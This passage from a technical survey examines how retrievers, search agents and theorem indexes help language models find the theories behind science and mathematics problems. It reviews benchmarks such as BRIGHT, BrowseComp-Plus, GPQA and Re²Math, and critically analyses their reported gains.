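| BM25 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| BGE-large | 15.7 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 13.8 |
| Diver-Retriever-4B | 30.4 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 37.7 | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| Reason-Embed-4B | 42.4 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 45.5 | 36.9 |

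In the "find the theorem" column, which matters most here, BM25 and the ordinary retriever hardly ever ranked the right theorem near the top, while Reason-Embed-4B scored 45.5. A retriever can therefore learn to connect a problem with a theorem that shares few words with it. On competition mathematics, however, even Reason-Embed-4B scored only 11.3. Competition problems probably make the theorem they depend on harder to recognize, because working out which one applies is a large part of the challenge.

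The highest score I found for a single search with the original question is 36.9. *Learning When to Think* (2026), from October, reports 34.7 for AURA, a retriever that can reason before it searches. AURA beat every other system tested, but the strongest ordinary retriever scored 28.9, so the comparison can't have included Reason-Embed-4B. Systems that use a second model to re-sort the top results do better, and the best had reached 40.3 by June 2025. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports 53.4 for a search agent, but that average covers only four of the 12 sets, so it isn't comparable with the other scores.

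### Retrievers inside a search agent

BRIGHT gives the retriever one attempt, but an agent can read the results and search again. Zhao and colleagues built BRIGHT-Pro to test both situations. It has 739 questions from BRIGHT's seven Stack Exchange sets. The team left out the coding and theorem sets because it considered them too dependent on specialised syntax or formal logic.

Experts in each field split every question into the separate points a sound answer needs, 3.7 on average, and rated the importance of each. They also checked BRIGHT's original passages, removed those without explicit evidence for any point, and searched for better ones. A fair number of the originals were only weakly related to their questions, so some older BRIGHT scores are probably too low or too high for reasons unrelated to the retriever.

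The main score, α-nDCG, halves the credit for each further passage on a point that earlier results already cover. With one search on the original question, BGE-Reasoner-8B, a retriever trained for this kind of task, scored 68.0. BM25 scored 40.3 and came twelfth of 13.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten of the retrievers to the same agent, run by GPT-5 mini, on 175 of the questions. The agent wrote its own queries and got five passages per search. GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 against a reference based on the experts' points. These are four of the ten:

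| Retriever | α-nDCG after 1 search | α-nDCG after 3 searches | Answer grade after 3 searches | Searches when the agent chose when to stop | Answer grade then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 56.7 | 63.0 | 4.31 | 5.1 | 4.43 |
| DIVER-4B | 46.8 | 53.1 | 4.29 | 5.9 | 4.46 |
| BM25 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 4.12 | 5.7 | 4.42 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 35.2 | 43.5 | 4.14 | 7.1 | 4.35 |

BM25 probably recovered mainly because the agent turned a long question into a short query. Zhao and colleagues credit the concrete keywords in the agent's follow-up queries, but these explain only part of the recovery, since BM25 was already fourth of ten retrievers after a single search and the others gained about as much from later searches.

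When the agent could keep searching, the grades were almost identical across retrievers. A poor retriever mostly led to extra searches, at least on Stack Exchange questions graded on a coarse scale. I don't expect this to carry over to theorems, where the agent may not know which words to try next.

More searches don't always help. In one run with a retriever that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, 12 searches returned 60 passages, only 28 of them distinct, and missed the two most important points. In another run, the agent searched 13 times without finding either of the right documents and wrongly concluded that a piece of software was obsolete.

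### Retrievers that read the agent's reasoning

In those tests the retriever received only the query. Agents usually write some reasoning before each search. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever that also takes this reasoning as input. In their example, an agent looking for a musician searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary retriever returned pages about video game studios. The agent had written in its reasoning that it wanted a composer, that earlier searches had identified the award in the question as a Grammy, and that the musical style was probably progressive house.

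To make training examples, Chen and colleagues ran an agent on questions with known answers and recorded its reasoning and query at every search. For each search they did the following:

1. An ordinary retriever fetched 50 documents, and the program added the documents known to support the answer.
2. A language model that knew the question and its answer sorted them by how well they served that particular search.
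3. The top document became the example to match, and the bottom seven became examples to avoid.

AgentIR is a retriever with 4 billion parameters, trained on 5,238 examples taken only from runs that ended in the right answer. It was tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that can take more than 20 searches each, over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, accuracy was 34.0% using BM25, 48.7% using the same retriever before training, and 66.3% using AgentIR. The agent averaged 25.9 searches with AgentIR, compared with 31.0 before training. When the agent could also open full documents, accuracy was 68.1% with AgentIR and 51.9% with an ordinary retriever twice its size.

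Adding the reasoning without any training raised accuracy from 48.7% to 55.5%. Training on queries alone helped more, raising it to 59.4%. With another agent, GLM-4.7, adding the reasoning without training barely helped (50.5% to 50.9%). Giving the retriever the agent's recent history, including old queries and documents, was no better than using only the current reasoning, and usually worse. Older reasoning contains guesses that the agent has since dropped.

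Chen and colleagues also tried a HyDE-style retriever, which searches using made-up text. It scored 31.1%, below BM25. For the query about the backroom studio, it invented a company called Backroom Studio.

In scientific problems, an agent's reasoning often describes what is missing even when its query doesn't, so a retriever that reads both could find better passages. For example, an agent might write "I need the average wait, but the pattern can overlap itself" and then search for "coin pattern expected value". But a wrong idea in the reasoning, such as detailed balance in the beads problem, could misdirect the retriever just as easily. Chen and colleagues' results can't settle which effect is larger when the missing item is a theory, because the questions in BrowseComp-Plus are about identifying particular people and things.

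### Searching theorem by theorem

Most search tools return whole papers, and the title and abstract rarely mention a lemma on page 30. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) extracted 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, almost all from the preprint server arXiv, and indexed each one separately. A language model wrote a short plain-English description of each statement, and a trained retriever compares a query with these descriptions. A small retriever put the right theorem in its top 20 for 25.2% of queries when it searched the descriptions, and for 9.0% when it searched the original formula code.

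Three research mathematicians wrote 111 queries describing, from memory, theorems they knew. The full system had the right theorem in its top 20 results for 45.0% of the queries. Gemini 3 Pro found it for 27.0% and ChatGPT 5.2 with search for 19.8%, although for these two a correct theorem with the wrong number counted as a miss. Google can't return individual theorems, but it found the right paper for 37.8% of queries, compared with 56.8% for the theorem index.

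The 45% is probably optimistic for a solver, because Alexander and colleagues chose their system's settings partly with the same queries, and the mathematicians, unlike a solver, already knew the theorem they were describing. When the collection was cut to 7,356 statements in algebraic geometry, a similar setup had the right theorem in the top 20 for 73.7% of queries. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from searching among millions of similar-looking statements.

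*Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable index of 8.07 million statements from 1,900 textbooks and 435,000 journal papers published between 1826 and 2025. Ju and colleagues preferred journals because peer review makes the statements more reliable. Theorems often begin "under the assumptions above" and make no sense alone, so their program traces which earlier definitions and results each statement depends on, then rewrites the statements in order, adding what each one needs. This should make missing conditions easier to notice, but they didn't measure how often their search engine finds the right result.

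Some newer tests come closer to a solver's situation. *TheoremGraph* (2026) uses a test with up to six kinds of query for the same theorem, including its nickname and a special case. The special-case queries are the most relevant, because a problem is usually a special case of a theorem. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) starts from a statement to prove and looks for all the library lemmas its proof needs, and *Re²Math* (2026) has an agent identify the missing result before it searches.

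### Solutions to problems listed as open

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the many problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. "Open" there often means only that nobody had found a published solution.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe giving GPT-5 every open problem and telling it to search the internet for a solution. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten and notable partial results on ten others.

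Problem 515 is the best example of a theory that appears under another name. It concerns a function f that is smooth over the whole complex plane and isn't a polynomial. The question is whether there is a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ stays finite for every positive λ. The paper that settles it never mentions Erdős or the problem, and studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. If F is λ log|f|, then e^(−F) is 1/|f|^λ, so the general result covers the problem.

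The logarithm is minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the result applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows that value. It does, and GPT-5 helped Sawhney and Sellke find the parts of the paper that show it.

The solution to problem 1043 was a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the supporting work was in an earlier paper in German. Even a theorem index could miss a result like that, because it isn't labelled as a theorem.

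These cases show that a search can find a solution worded differently from the problem. We can't tell how often this happens, because nobody knows how many of the remaining open problems have published solutions that GPT-5 missed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists 24 Erdős problems that AI solved with little human help before people found comparable published work. Bloom notes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, though he names a few important exceptions.

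In a less successful case from Bubeck and colleagues' report, two researchers asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, and after several wrong arguments it produced an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro afresh what was known about the question, it found Alon's paper. The wording probably mattered, since the first request was for a solution and the later one was for existing work.

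In the Erdős searches, GPT-5 started from a precise question that somebody had already answered, or nearly answered, in print, which is an advantage most solvers lack. Usually no paper answers an exam question directly, so the search has to find the general theory behind it, as it did for problem 515. For that problem, GPT-5 needed the standard fact that log|f| is subharmonic, which it very likely knew from training.

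### Which collection to search

No retriever can return a theory that its collection doesn't contain. The main choices have different gaps:

| Collection | Likely to contain | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open web | Names and informal explanations of well-known theories, worked examples, many full papers | Paywalled papers, and specialist results that rank below popular pages |
| Scholarly index | Specialist and recent papers, by title and abstract | Lemmas and remarks that the abstract doesn't mention |
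| Textbooks | Standard theories with their conditions, proofs and examples | Recent or very specialised results |
| Curated collection | Selected passages or statements in a form that is easy to search | Whatever the curators left out, and conditions stated elsewhere in the source |

The web is good for learning what a theory is called, but some pages are unreliable, such as exercise sites with wrong answers, and a search may turn up the solved question itself. Scholarly indexes can be poor for finding a particular result. arXiv's search, which doesn't cover the papers' full text, put the right paper in the top 20 for only 2.7% of Alexander and colleagues' queries.

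For exam-style problems, a textbook is probably the best place to start, because most such problems rest on established theory and textbooks usually state the conditions near the formula. Yu's collection has 1,371 searchable records, each a complete textbook section, so that a formula comes with its explanation and conventions. Some definitions are still in other chapters. Yu checked that a sample query returns the right section but didn't measure retrieval over a representative set of queries.

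A research problem is more likely to need a theorem index, perhaps after a web search has supplied the right terms.

An empty search result can also suggest that the theory isn't in the collection, but only some retrievers can return one. Yu's retriever matches words, so it can return no passage when no terms match the query. A retriever that compares embeddings normally returns the nearest documents however distant they are, so when the theory is missing, the model gets only distractors.

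## Feeding retrieved material back into the reasoning

When the retriever returns documents, an agent is usually partway through a solution and needs one missing piece of information. The simplest way to use the documents is to paste them into the text at that point and let the model continue. Li and colleagues tried this and found that long pages could disrupt the reasoning. Their system, Search-o1, has the model condense the pages first and inserts only the short result.

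### How Search-o1 works

Search-o1 uses QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. The instructions tell the model that it can search the web by writing a query between an opening and a closing marker, and they set a maximum number of searches.

In the trans-cinnamaldehyde example, the model writes its query for the compound's structure between the markers. The program pauses the model at the closing marker, sends the query to Bing and fetches the text of the top ten pages.

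The same model then does a separate job, which Li and colleagues call Reason-in-Documents. Its input contains the query, the ten pages and everything it had written before the pause. The instructions ask for accurate information that helps with the query and moves the reasoning forward. The model first writes an analysis of the pages, then a short result under the heading "Final Information". If the pages are no use, it writes "No helpful information found" instead. The program copies only this result into the original text, between two more markers, and the model resumes its reasoning. In pseudocode:

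```
text = instructions + question
repeat:
    the model continues text until it closes a query or finishes
    if it has finished: return its answer
    query  = the words between the query markers
    pages  = the ten best web pages for query
    result = the model's short summary of pages,
             written with query and text in view
    text   = text + result (between the result markers)
```

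The pages and the analysis never enter the main text. RAISE similarly keeps its passages out of later steps by passing on only the answers to its sub-questions.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for not inserting whole pages. Most of a web page has nothing to do with the query, so it adds noise and interrupts the reasoning. They also think that heavy training on problem solving has weakened reasoning models' ability to understand long documents. The second reason is a little awkward, because the same model still has to read those pages in the condensing pass. The pass may help anyway, since the model has one narrow question to answer and no solution to keep track of.

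The harm is clearest in their results on 112 programming problems. The model solved 37 without search, 27 with standard RAG, and 30 when it searched for itself and read the results directly. With the condensing pass it solved 37 again, so condensing removed the harm, but search still gave no gain over the model alone.

### What condensing can leave out

One sentence is enough to pass on the structure of a compound, but a summary of a theory must also include the conditions under which it holds, and these can easily be left out. Suppose a query about the biased coin returns a page on fair coins, and the condensed result reads "the expected number of tosses for HTH is 2³ + 2¹ = 10". The result omits the word "fair", and the main model doesn't receive the page itself, so it has no indication that the formula doesn't apply.

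*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models drop such details. In 1,364 of its cases, a text of about 2,500 tokens contains a chain of invented facts, one of which holds only under a stated condition. The model has to shorten the text for a given question, and passes only if it keeps the condition and every fact in the chain. The prompts included worked examples of the task.

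| Model | Cases where everything needed survived |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.0% |

Four programs built for compression all scored below 20%. Some failures lost a fact rather than a condition, so the table overstates how often conditions are lost. The models also shortened the texts by a factor of 20 or more, which leaves little room for detail. Still, the texts were short compared with ten web pages, and the models were given the question they were shortening for.

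The model that condenses retrieved pages can also discard the right one. *QREF* (2026) describes a search agent that filters its results before reading them, with instructions to discard any that are "overly general" or "background-only". Those instructions are sensible when the agent is looking for a person or a date, but they might lead it to discard a general theorem about random strings of letters that would help answer a question about a coin.

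Search-o1 includes the reasoning so far in the input to the condensing pass, which could help or hurt here. If that reasoning mentions the 0.6, the model may notice that a fair-coin formula is wrong. If it already follows the wrong theory, the instruction to advance it will lead the model to favour passages that agree with the mistake.

### Results on GPQA

Li and colleagues published their results in January 2025. The main test was GPQA's diamond set of 198 questions. The percentages fit a split of 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, and the numbers of correct answers in the last column are calculated from that split. In the "agentic search" rows, the model runs its own searches, reads ten short extracts and can open full pages, but the text is not condensed. Qwen2.5 is a model of the same size without the long reasoning.

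| Model and method | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All | Correct out of 198 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ, no search | 75.6% | 39.8% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 115 |
| QwQ, standard RAG | 76.7% | 38.7% | 73.7% | 58.6% | 116 |
| QwQ, agentic search | 76.7% | 46.2% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 122 |
| QwQ, Search-o1 | 77.9% | 47.3% | 78.9% | 63.6% | 126 |
| Qwen2.5, no search | 57.0% | 33.3% | 52.6% | 45.5% | 90 |
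| Qwen2.5, standard RAG | 57.0% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 47.5% | 94 |
| Qwen2.5, agentic search | 58.1% | 33.3% | 63.2% | 47.0% | 93 |

Standard RAG gave QwQ one more correct answer. Letting the model write its own queries added six more, and condensing the retrieved pages added another four. Li and colleagues also report that agentic search with condensing, using only one page, beat both no search and standard RAG with ten pages.

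Qwen2.5 did no better with agentic search than with standard RAG, and in mathematics it did worse. On 500 competition-style problems, it scored 75.8% without search, 82.6% with standard RAG and 74.8% with agentic search. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary models can't use search effectively on complex problems. A narrower explanation fits the figures just as well, namely that a model that reasons only briefly writes its queries before it has worked out what it is missing.

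They also ran a larger version of GPQA with 546 questions, which includes the 198:

| Who answered | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ, no search | 61.7% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 51.8% |
| QwQ, standard RAG | 64.3% | 38.3% | 66.7% | 54.6% |
| QwQ, Search-o1 | 68.7% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 57.9% |
| Human experts in their own field | 57.9% | 72.6% | 68.9% | |

Search-o1 outscored the physicists in physics and matched the biologists in biology, but QwQ had already outscored the physicists without search. In chemistry, Search-o1 still scored more than 30 points below the chemists, so web search fell far short of replacing a chemist's training.

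### How much of the gain is real

The gain on the 198 questions is 11 correct answers, from 115 to 126. Both runs involve chance, because the model picks its words partly at random. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.581 × 0.419 + 0.636 × 0.364)/198] ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The gain is 5.6 points, about 1.1 standard errors. If search made no difference at all, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would turn up about one time in four.

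This treatment is probably too harsh, since both runs answered the same questions and many of those are easy or hopeless with or without search. The standard error of the gain depends on how many answers changed. If search fixed 21 answers and spoiled 10, the gain would be about 2 standard errors. If it fixed 40 and spoiled 29, the gain would be about 1.3. Li and colleagues report only the totals in their tables, so we can't tell which case is closer.

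On the 546 questions, the number of correct answers rose by 33, from 283 to 316, which is 2.0 standard errors under the harsher treatment. This is better evidence, but not independent confirmation, because the question sets overlap. Search-o1 also solved 16 more of the 500 mathematics problems than QwQ alone and one more in each of two small competition sets, and it tied on programming. A small gain from search is therefore more likely than none.

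The split by science is much less reliable, because the science that gained most differed between the two question sets. On the 198 questions, chemistry supplied seven of the 11 extra answers and physics only two. On the 546 questions, physics supplied 16 and chemistry eight. These results therefore don't establish that search helps most in chemistry, where a solver often lacks a fact such as a structure. If the gains on the smaller set carried over to the larger one, the 121 additional chemistry questions contributed only one extra answer, while the additional physics questions contributed 14.

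Another problem is that when a run with retrieval gave no final answer, Li and colleagues used the answer from the no-search run, a rule they took from the GPQA paper. This makes sense in a product, where some answer is better than none, but in a comparison it gives the retrieval methods a second attempt that the no-search condition doesn't get.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Search-o1 run failed to answer 20 questions and the no-search run got ten of those right. Ten of Search-o1's 126 correct answers would then come from the no-search run, and without them Search-o1 would have 116, about the same as QwQ alone. The true number of borrowed correct answers may be much smaller, but the fallback can only raise the retrieval scores, and the results table doesn't separate borrowed answers from the rest. The comparison would be fairer if the no-search model got a second run whenever its first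 ended without an answer.

Three months later, the same team repeated the test with the final version of QwQ-32B in *WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The model answered 127 questions correctly (64.1%) without search, 128 (64.6%) with standard RAG and 133 (67.2%) with Search-o1. The gain from Search-o1 shrank from 11 questions to six. The newer model without search also did slightly better than the older one with Search-o1, so a few months of ordinary progress in the model raised the score as much as the whole search system had.

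On 500 text-only questions from HLE, QwQ got 48 right without search, 36 with standard RAG and 54 with Search-o1. In mathematics, where the missing knowledge is most likely to be a theorem, it scored 12.6% without search, 7.9% with standard RAG and 12.1% with Search-o1. Standard RAG, which pastes in ten pages found by searching for the question itself, clearly lowered the mathematics score, and Search-o1 brought it back to roughly what the model scored without search.

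### What later agents add to the loop

Search-o1 reads the ten pages the search engine returns. While WebThinker's main reasoning is paused, a separate chain of reasoning can also search again, click links and buttons on a page, and read what opens. It continues until it has a short answer to return to the main reasoning.

This agent scored 68.7% on the 198 GPQA questions and 13.0% on the 500 HLE questions. The team then trained it to prefer attempts that ended in a correct answer and, among those, attempts with fewer tool calls. The scores rose to 70.7% and 15.8%. The HLE result is 79 correct answers, compared with 48 without search. The difference is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning, though, because the training questions included SuperGPQA and mathematics problems.

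Clicking links did little for the science questions. The trained agent still scored 69.7% on GPQA and 15.2% on HLE without that ability. Its score fell from 48.5% to 42.7% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require browsing. Perhaps science questions less often depend on information several links deep in a particular site.

By 2026, the basic design was standard. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write it as a growing list. At step t, the model has in front of it

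I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁

where I stands for the instructions and the task, each a for something the model wrote, and each o for what came back. In their search test, the model could run a query, open a document by its number, or finish with an answer. Each result went onto the end of the list.

The list of retrieved material gets long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that research agents make up to hundreds of tool calls per question on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Developers have dealt with this in several ways, the first of which is to limit what enters the list.

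The system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) filters search results twice. A model first picks pages by title and extract, then opens them and keeps only those with useful evidence. It saves the important passages in their original wording next to a short summary. Keeping the original wording takes more space, but it should preserve conditions that a summary would lose.

In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, Claude writes and runs a program that filters the search results before they reach its input. Anthropic reports that this improved performance by an average of 11% across two search benchmarks while using 24% fewer input tokens. Neither benchmark is about scientific theory, and a program that filters by keyword would, like BM25, tend to miss theorems worded differently from the query.

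By default, Claude may not search at all on such questions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, it answers directly when a request rests on stable knowledge, such as maths and science fundamentals. Developers can instruct it to search more readily. Someone who wants it to look up the theorem behind an exam problem would probably have to ask.

Once the list is too long, agents shorten it. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, the model writes a summary whenever the list reaches a fixed length, and the new list is

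I, summary, the last k steps

When an agent compacts its context, anything left out of the shortened version is lost. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that current systems compact well before they reach the model's limit, because performance drops as the input fills up. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* criticises both common rules for when to compact. An agent that waits until it is nearly out of space works for a long time with outdated and mistaken text in its context, and one that compacts at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a step and lose something it still needs.

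A theorem's condition can be dropped when the material is first condensed or in any of these summaries. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping the condition, it would still be there after three summaries only 73% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues trained a model to write better summaries by adding a second reward to the usual one for a right answer. This reward is higher the more closely the model's probabilities for each next word, given the summary, match its probabilities given the full history. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on 150 hard search questions by 4.6 points over training with the usual reward alone. The method preserves whatever the model would have done with the full history, including its mistakes.

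Other designs change what an agent keeps. *QUEST* (2026) replaces the free-form summary with a structured note that separates what the agent knows, what it doubts and what it still has to verify. An unchecked condition on a theory, such as "holds only if the coin is fair", would fit well in the last part.

In *ACM* (2026), the program saves the original messages to disk under a number whenever it compresses them, so the agent can query them later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve earlier context, whereas models historically relied on summaries. Access to the original page is valuable as long as the agent recognizes that the summary may have left something out.

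Agents can also calculate. *Agentic Reasoning* (Wu, Zhu and Liu, 2025) sends computations to a separate model that writes and runs code, and it keeps a map of the concepts in the reasoning so far that the main model can query. The paper reports 88.1% in physics, 58.3% in chemistry and 79.6% in biology on the 198 GPQA questions. These scores are 10 to 11 points above Search-o1 in physics and chemistry and about level with it in biology. But the table doesn't list the model used, and in the *WebThinker* tests the large DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.7%, 57.0% and 84.2% without tools, so these figures are not evidence that the tools helped.

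### Checking an answer against the documents

An agent can also run several times on the same question. A common way to choose among the answers is to take the one from the run in which the model gave its own words the highest probability. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works poorly for search agents. A model gives a high probability to words it copies from a document in its input, whether or not the document is the right one. In the median run studied, 93% of the content words also appeared in the retrieved documents. Even on questions where all eight runs were wrong, the average confidence was 87% of its highest level.

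Their alternative ignores the model's confidence and looks at the documents. For each run, it takes the set of words in the final written answer and finds the retrieved document that contains most of them:

weight = the largest value, over all documents, of (answer words found in the document) / (all answer words)

The overlap method weights each run's vote by overlap with the documents and picks the answer with the largest total weight. With Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, a single run was right 51.6% of the time. A plain majority vote over eight runs was right 62.0% of the time, a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.7% of the time, and the overlap method was right 71.1% of the time. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the overlap method was always best or tied for best.

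Voting by word overlap with the sources would probably do badly on a problem that needs a theory, because the answer usually has to be calculated and isn't written in any document. In Kook and colleagues' analysis, numbers carried more of the signal than any other kind of word. For the biased coin, a run that copied "the expected number of tosses is 10" from a page on fair coins would match its source closely. A run that found the general theorem and worked out 8.6 would match less well, and the vote would lean toward the wrong answer. Such a problem needs a check on whether the formula applies, which word overlap can't provide.

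### Using retrieved background to rewrite the question

The methods so far add retrieved material to the model's reasoning. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) instead uses background material to change the question. It tests this on several datasets, including HLE biology and chemistry questions for which experts had checked the answers and supplied supporting literature.

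To prepare the material, the researchers had one model remove the answer from the background text. Another model then used that text to rewrite the question, spelling out assumptions and adding context without giving the answer away. A judge model rated how much each version of the question gave away, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that gave away more than the original or differed too much from it.

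GPT-5 mini answered 13.9% of the original HLE questions correctly and 37.2% of the rewritten ones, without seeing the background text in either case. Placing the background text in front of the original question didn't help consistently across the datasets. Averaged over all models and datasets, models scored 13 points higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals.

The model that rewrote the questions had been shown the correct answers, so this result is weaker evidence that a search can help a great deal without finding the answer. Majurski and Matuszek told the model never to reveal the answers, and the judge checked for leaks, but seeing them could still have helped it choose details that matter for reaching them.

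One of their own examples shows how this can happen. The original question is "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sulfide used in?" The background says nothing about zinc sulfide crystals except that they are used in lasers. The rewritten question asks which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. Neither the original question nor the background mentions the spectrum, so the rewriter most likely got the idea from the answer. The rewritten question doesn't state the answer, so a judge looking for giveaways could reasonably pass it, but it still indicates to the model what sort of answer to give.

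The hint could help much more in a scientific problem. A rewriter who knows that the biased coin's answer is 8.6, not 6.9, might add "note that the pattern can overlap with itself". This gives the solver the insight needed to find or choose the theorem without revealing the answer. The jump from 13.9% to 37.2% therefore combines the benefit of a clearer question with the benefit of such hints, and the experiment can't separate the two.

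Another result further weakens the case for rewriting. When Majurski and Matuszek had the answering model rewrite each question before answering it, the improvement disappeared. They conclude that rewriting and answering have to be separate steps. But a model that has seen the answer can't sensibly be tested on the question, so in this version it presumably rewrote the question without the answer. Losing the answer could explain the lost improvement just as well as combining the steps does.

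The rewritten HLE questions also had no consistent advantage over the original questions with the background placed in front. So on HLE, the background seems to have helped some models about as much as the rewriting did, though it didn't help consistently on the other question sets. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that harder questions benefit from having the full text available. They add that HLE and the other sets where rewriting had no such advantage were the ones published after the models' training data ended, so the large gains elsewhere may partly come from questions the models had already seen.

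The experiment shows that the wording of an HLE question can hold a model back, and a well-informed editor can fix this without stating the answer. But a search agent has only the question and whatever it found. To learn whether rewriting helps in practice, someone would have to repeat the test with a rewriter that has never seen the answers, using background found by a search engine instead of literature that experts picked for each question.

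## Checking that a found theorem applies to the problem

After an agent has found a theorem and kept all its conditions, it still has to decide whether the theorem applies to the problem. A theorem holds only for certain objects under certain assumptions, so the agent has to compare both with the step it is trying to justify.

### What has to match

*Re²Math*, the benchmark in which an agent has to identify the missing result in a research proof and then search for it, lists what its judge must compare. A theorem about a different quantity, or one that proves too little, fails just as surely as one whose assumptions are false. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, all of these true results fail to give the average wait for heads, tails, heads (HTH):

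| What has to match | A true result that doesn't help | Why it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | A formula for how often HTH appears in 100 tosses | It counts appearances, not the wait for the first one |
| Hypotheses | The rule that gives 10 tosses | It assumes a fair coin |
| Parameter range | A formula for coins that land heads at most half the time | This coin lands heads 60% of the time |
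| Quantifiers | "Some three-toss pattern takes more than 8 tosses on average" | It doesn't say which pattern |
| Strength of the conclusion | "The average wait for HTH is at most 20.8 tosses" | It gives only an upper limit |

The last result is the easiest to accept by mistake, because all its assumptions hold. Its proof splits the tosses into blocks of three. Each block is HTH with probability 0.144, so it takes 1/0.144 ≈ 6.94 blocks on average to get one, or about 20.8 tosses. The pattern can also appear across two blocks, so the true average wait is shorter, about 8.6 tosses.

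A theorem may also be stronger than the step requires. The general theorem about patterns applies to every coin, and a solver can use it here as long as the tosses are independent and the probabilities stay the same.

### Gaps taken from research proofs

*Re²Math* is a test built from published mathematics papers. Language models located each paper's main theorem, its proof, and the places where the proof cites another work for a result it needs. Each of these places became a gap for the tested model to fill. The model sees a summary of the paper's setting and up to five blocks of the proof before the citation, and must supply a theorem that justifies the next step, together with a source.

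The collection has 860 gaps from 631 papers. The test uses 200 of them, 40 from each of five broad areas of mathematics. Any theorem that closes the gap counts, because the same result often appears in several places. The model works through four stages:

1. It states what kind of result the proof needs next.
2. It writes one query, and Google Scholar returns 20 results.
3. It chooses one source from the titles and other listed details, and opens it.
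4. It extracts a theorem from that source.

A separate model then judges whether the source supports the extracted statement and whether the statement is enough for the step. In another version of the test, the researchers skipped the search and handed the model the paper that the original author had cited. The table gives the percentage of gaps on which each model succeeded:

| Model | Stated the need | Cited source in top 20 | Statement supported by its source | Usable theorem | Usable theorem, given the author's source |
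| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 12.7 (9 of 71) |
| Grok 4 | 26.5 | 4.5 | 41.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 (2 of 74) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.5 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 (1 of 74) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 25.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 (5 of 71) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 29.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 (2 of 74) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 (5 of 67) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 40.5 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 (2 of 74) |

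The models stated the need correctly for 2.0–43.5% of the gaps and got the cited source into the top 20 for 4.5–10.5%. They returned a statement supported by its source for 12.0–41.5%, but a usable theorem for only 1.0–7.0%. Across all seven models, the opened sources supported 345 statements, of which 45, about one in eight, were usable. Most of the rest were real mathematics that didn't fit the step.

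The scores for the earlier stages are harder to interpret. Kimi and Qwen were best at stating what was needed, but Qwen finished last. The researchers compared each model's description with a single stored one, so a model that describes another valid route fails this stage. Claude and DeepSeek both failed it on a gap about Brownian motion but still returned a usable theorem. The low scores for finding the cited source also matter less than they seem to, because 42 of the 45 successes used a different source.

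### A true theorem that was too weak

One of the gaps comes from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The proof uses a number q(G), the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the graph, which tends to be larger when the graph has more lines. For n points, the needed theorem is:

if q(G) ≥ (1 − 1/k + ε) · 2n, then G contains at least c · n^(k+1) groups of k + 1 points that are all joined to one another

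Here k is at least 2, ε is any positive number, and c depends on k and ε but not on n. When k = 2, the groups are triangles and the condition is that q(G) exceeds n by a fixed proportion. Some graphs with q(G) = n have no triangles, such as the graph made by splitting the points into two equal halves and joining each point to all the points in the other half and to no others.

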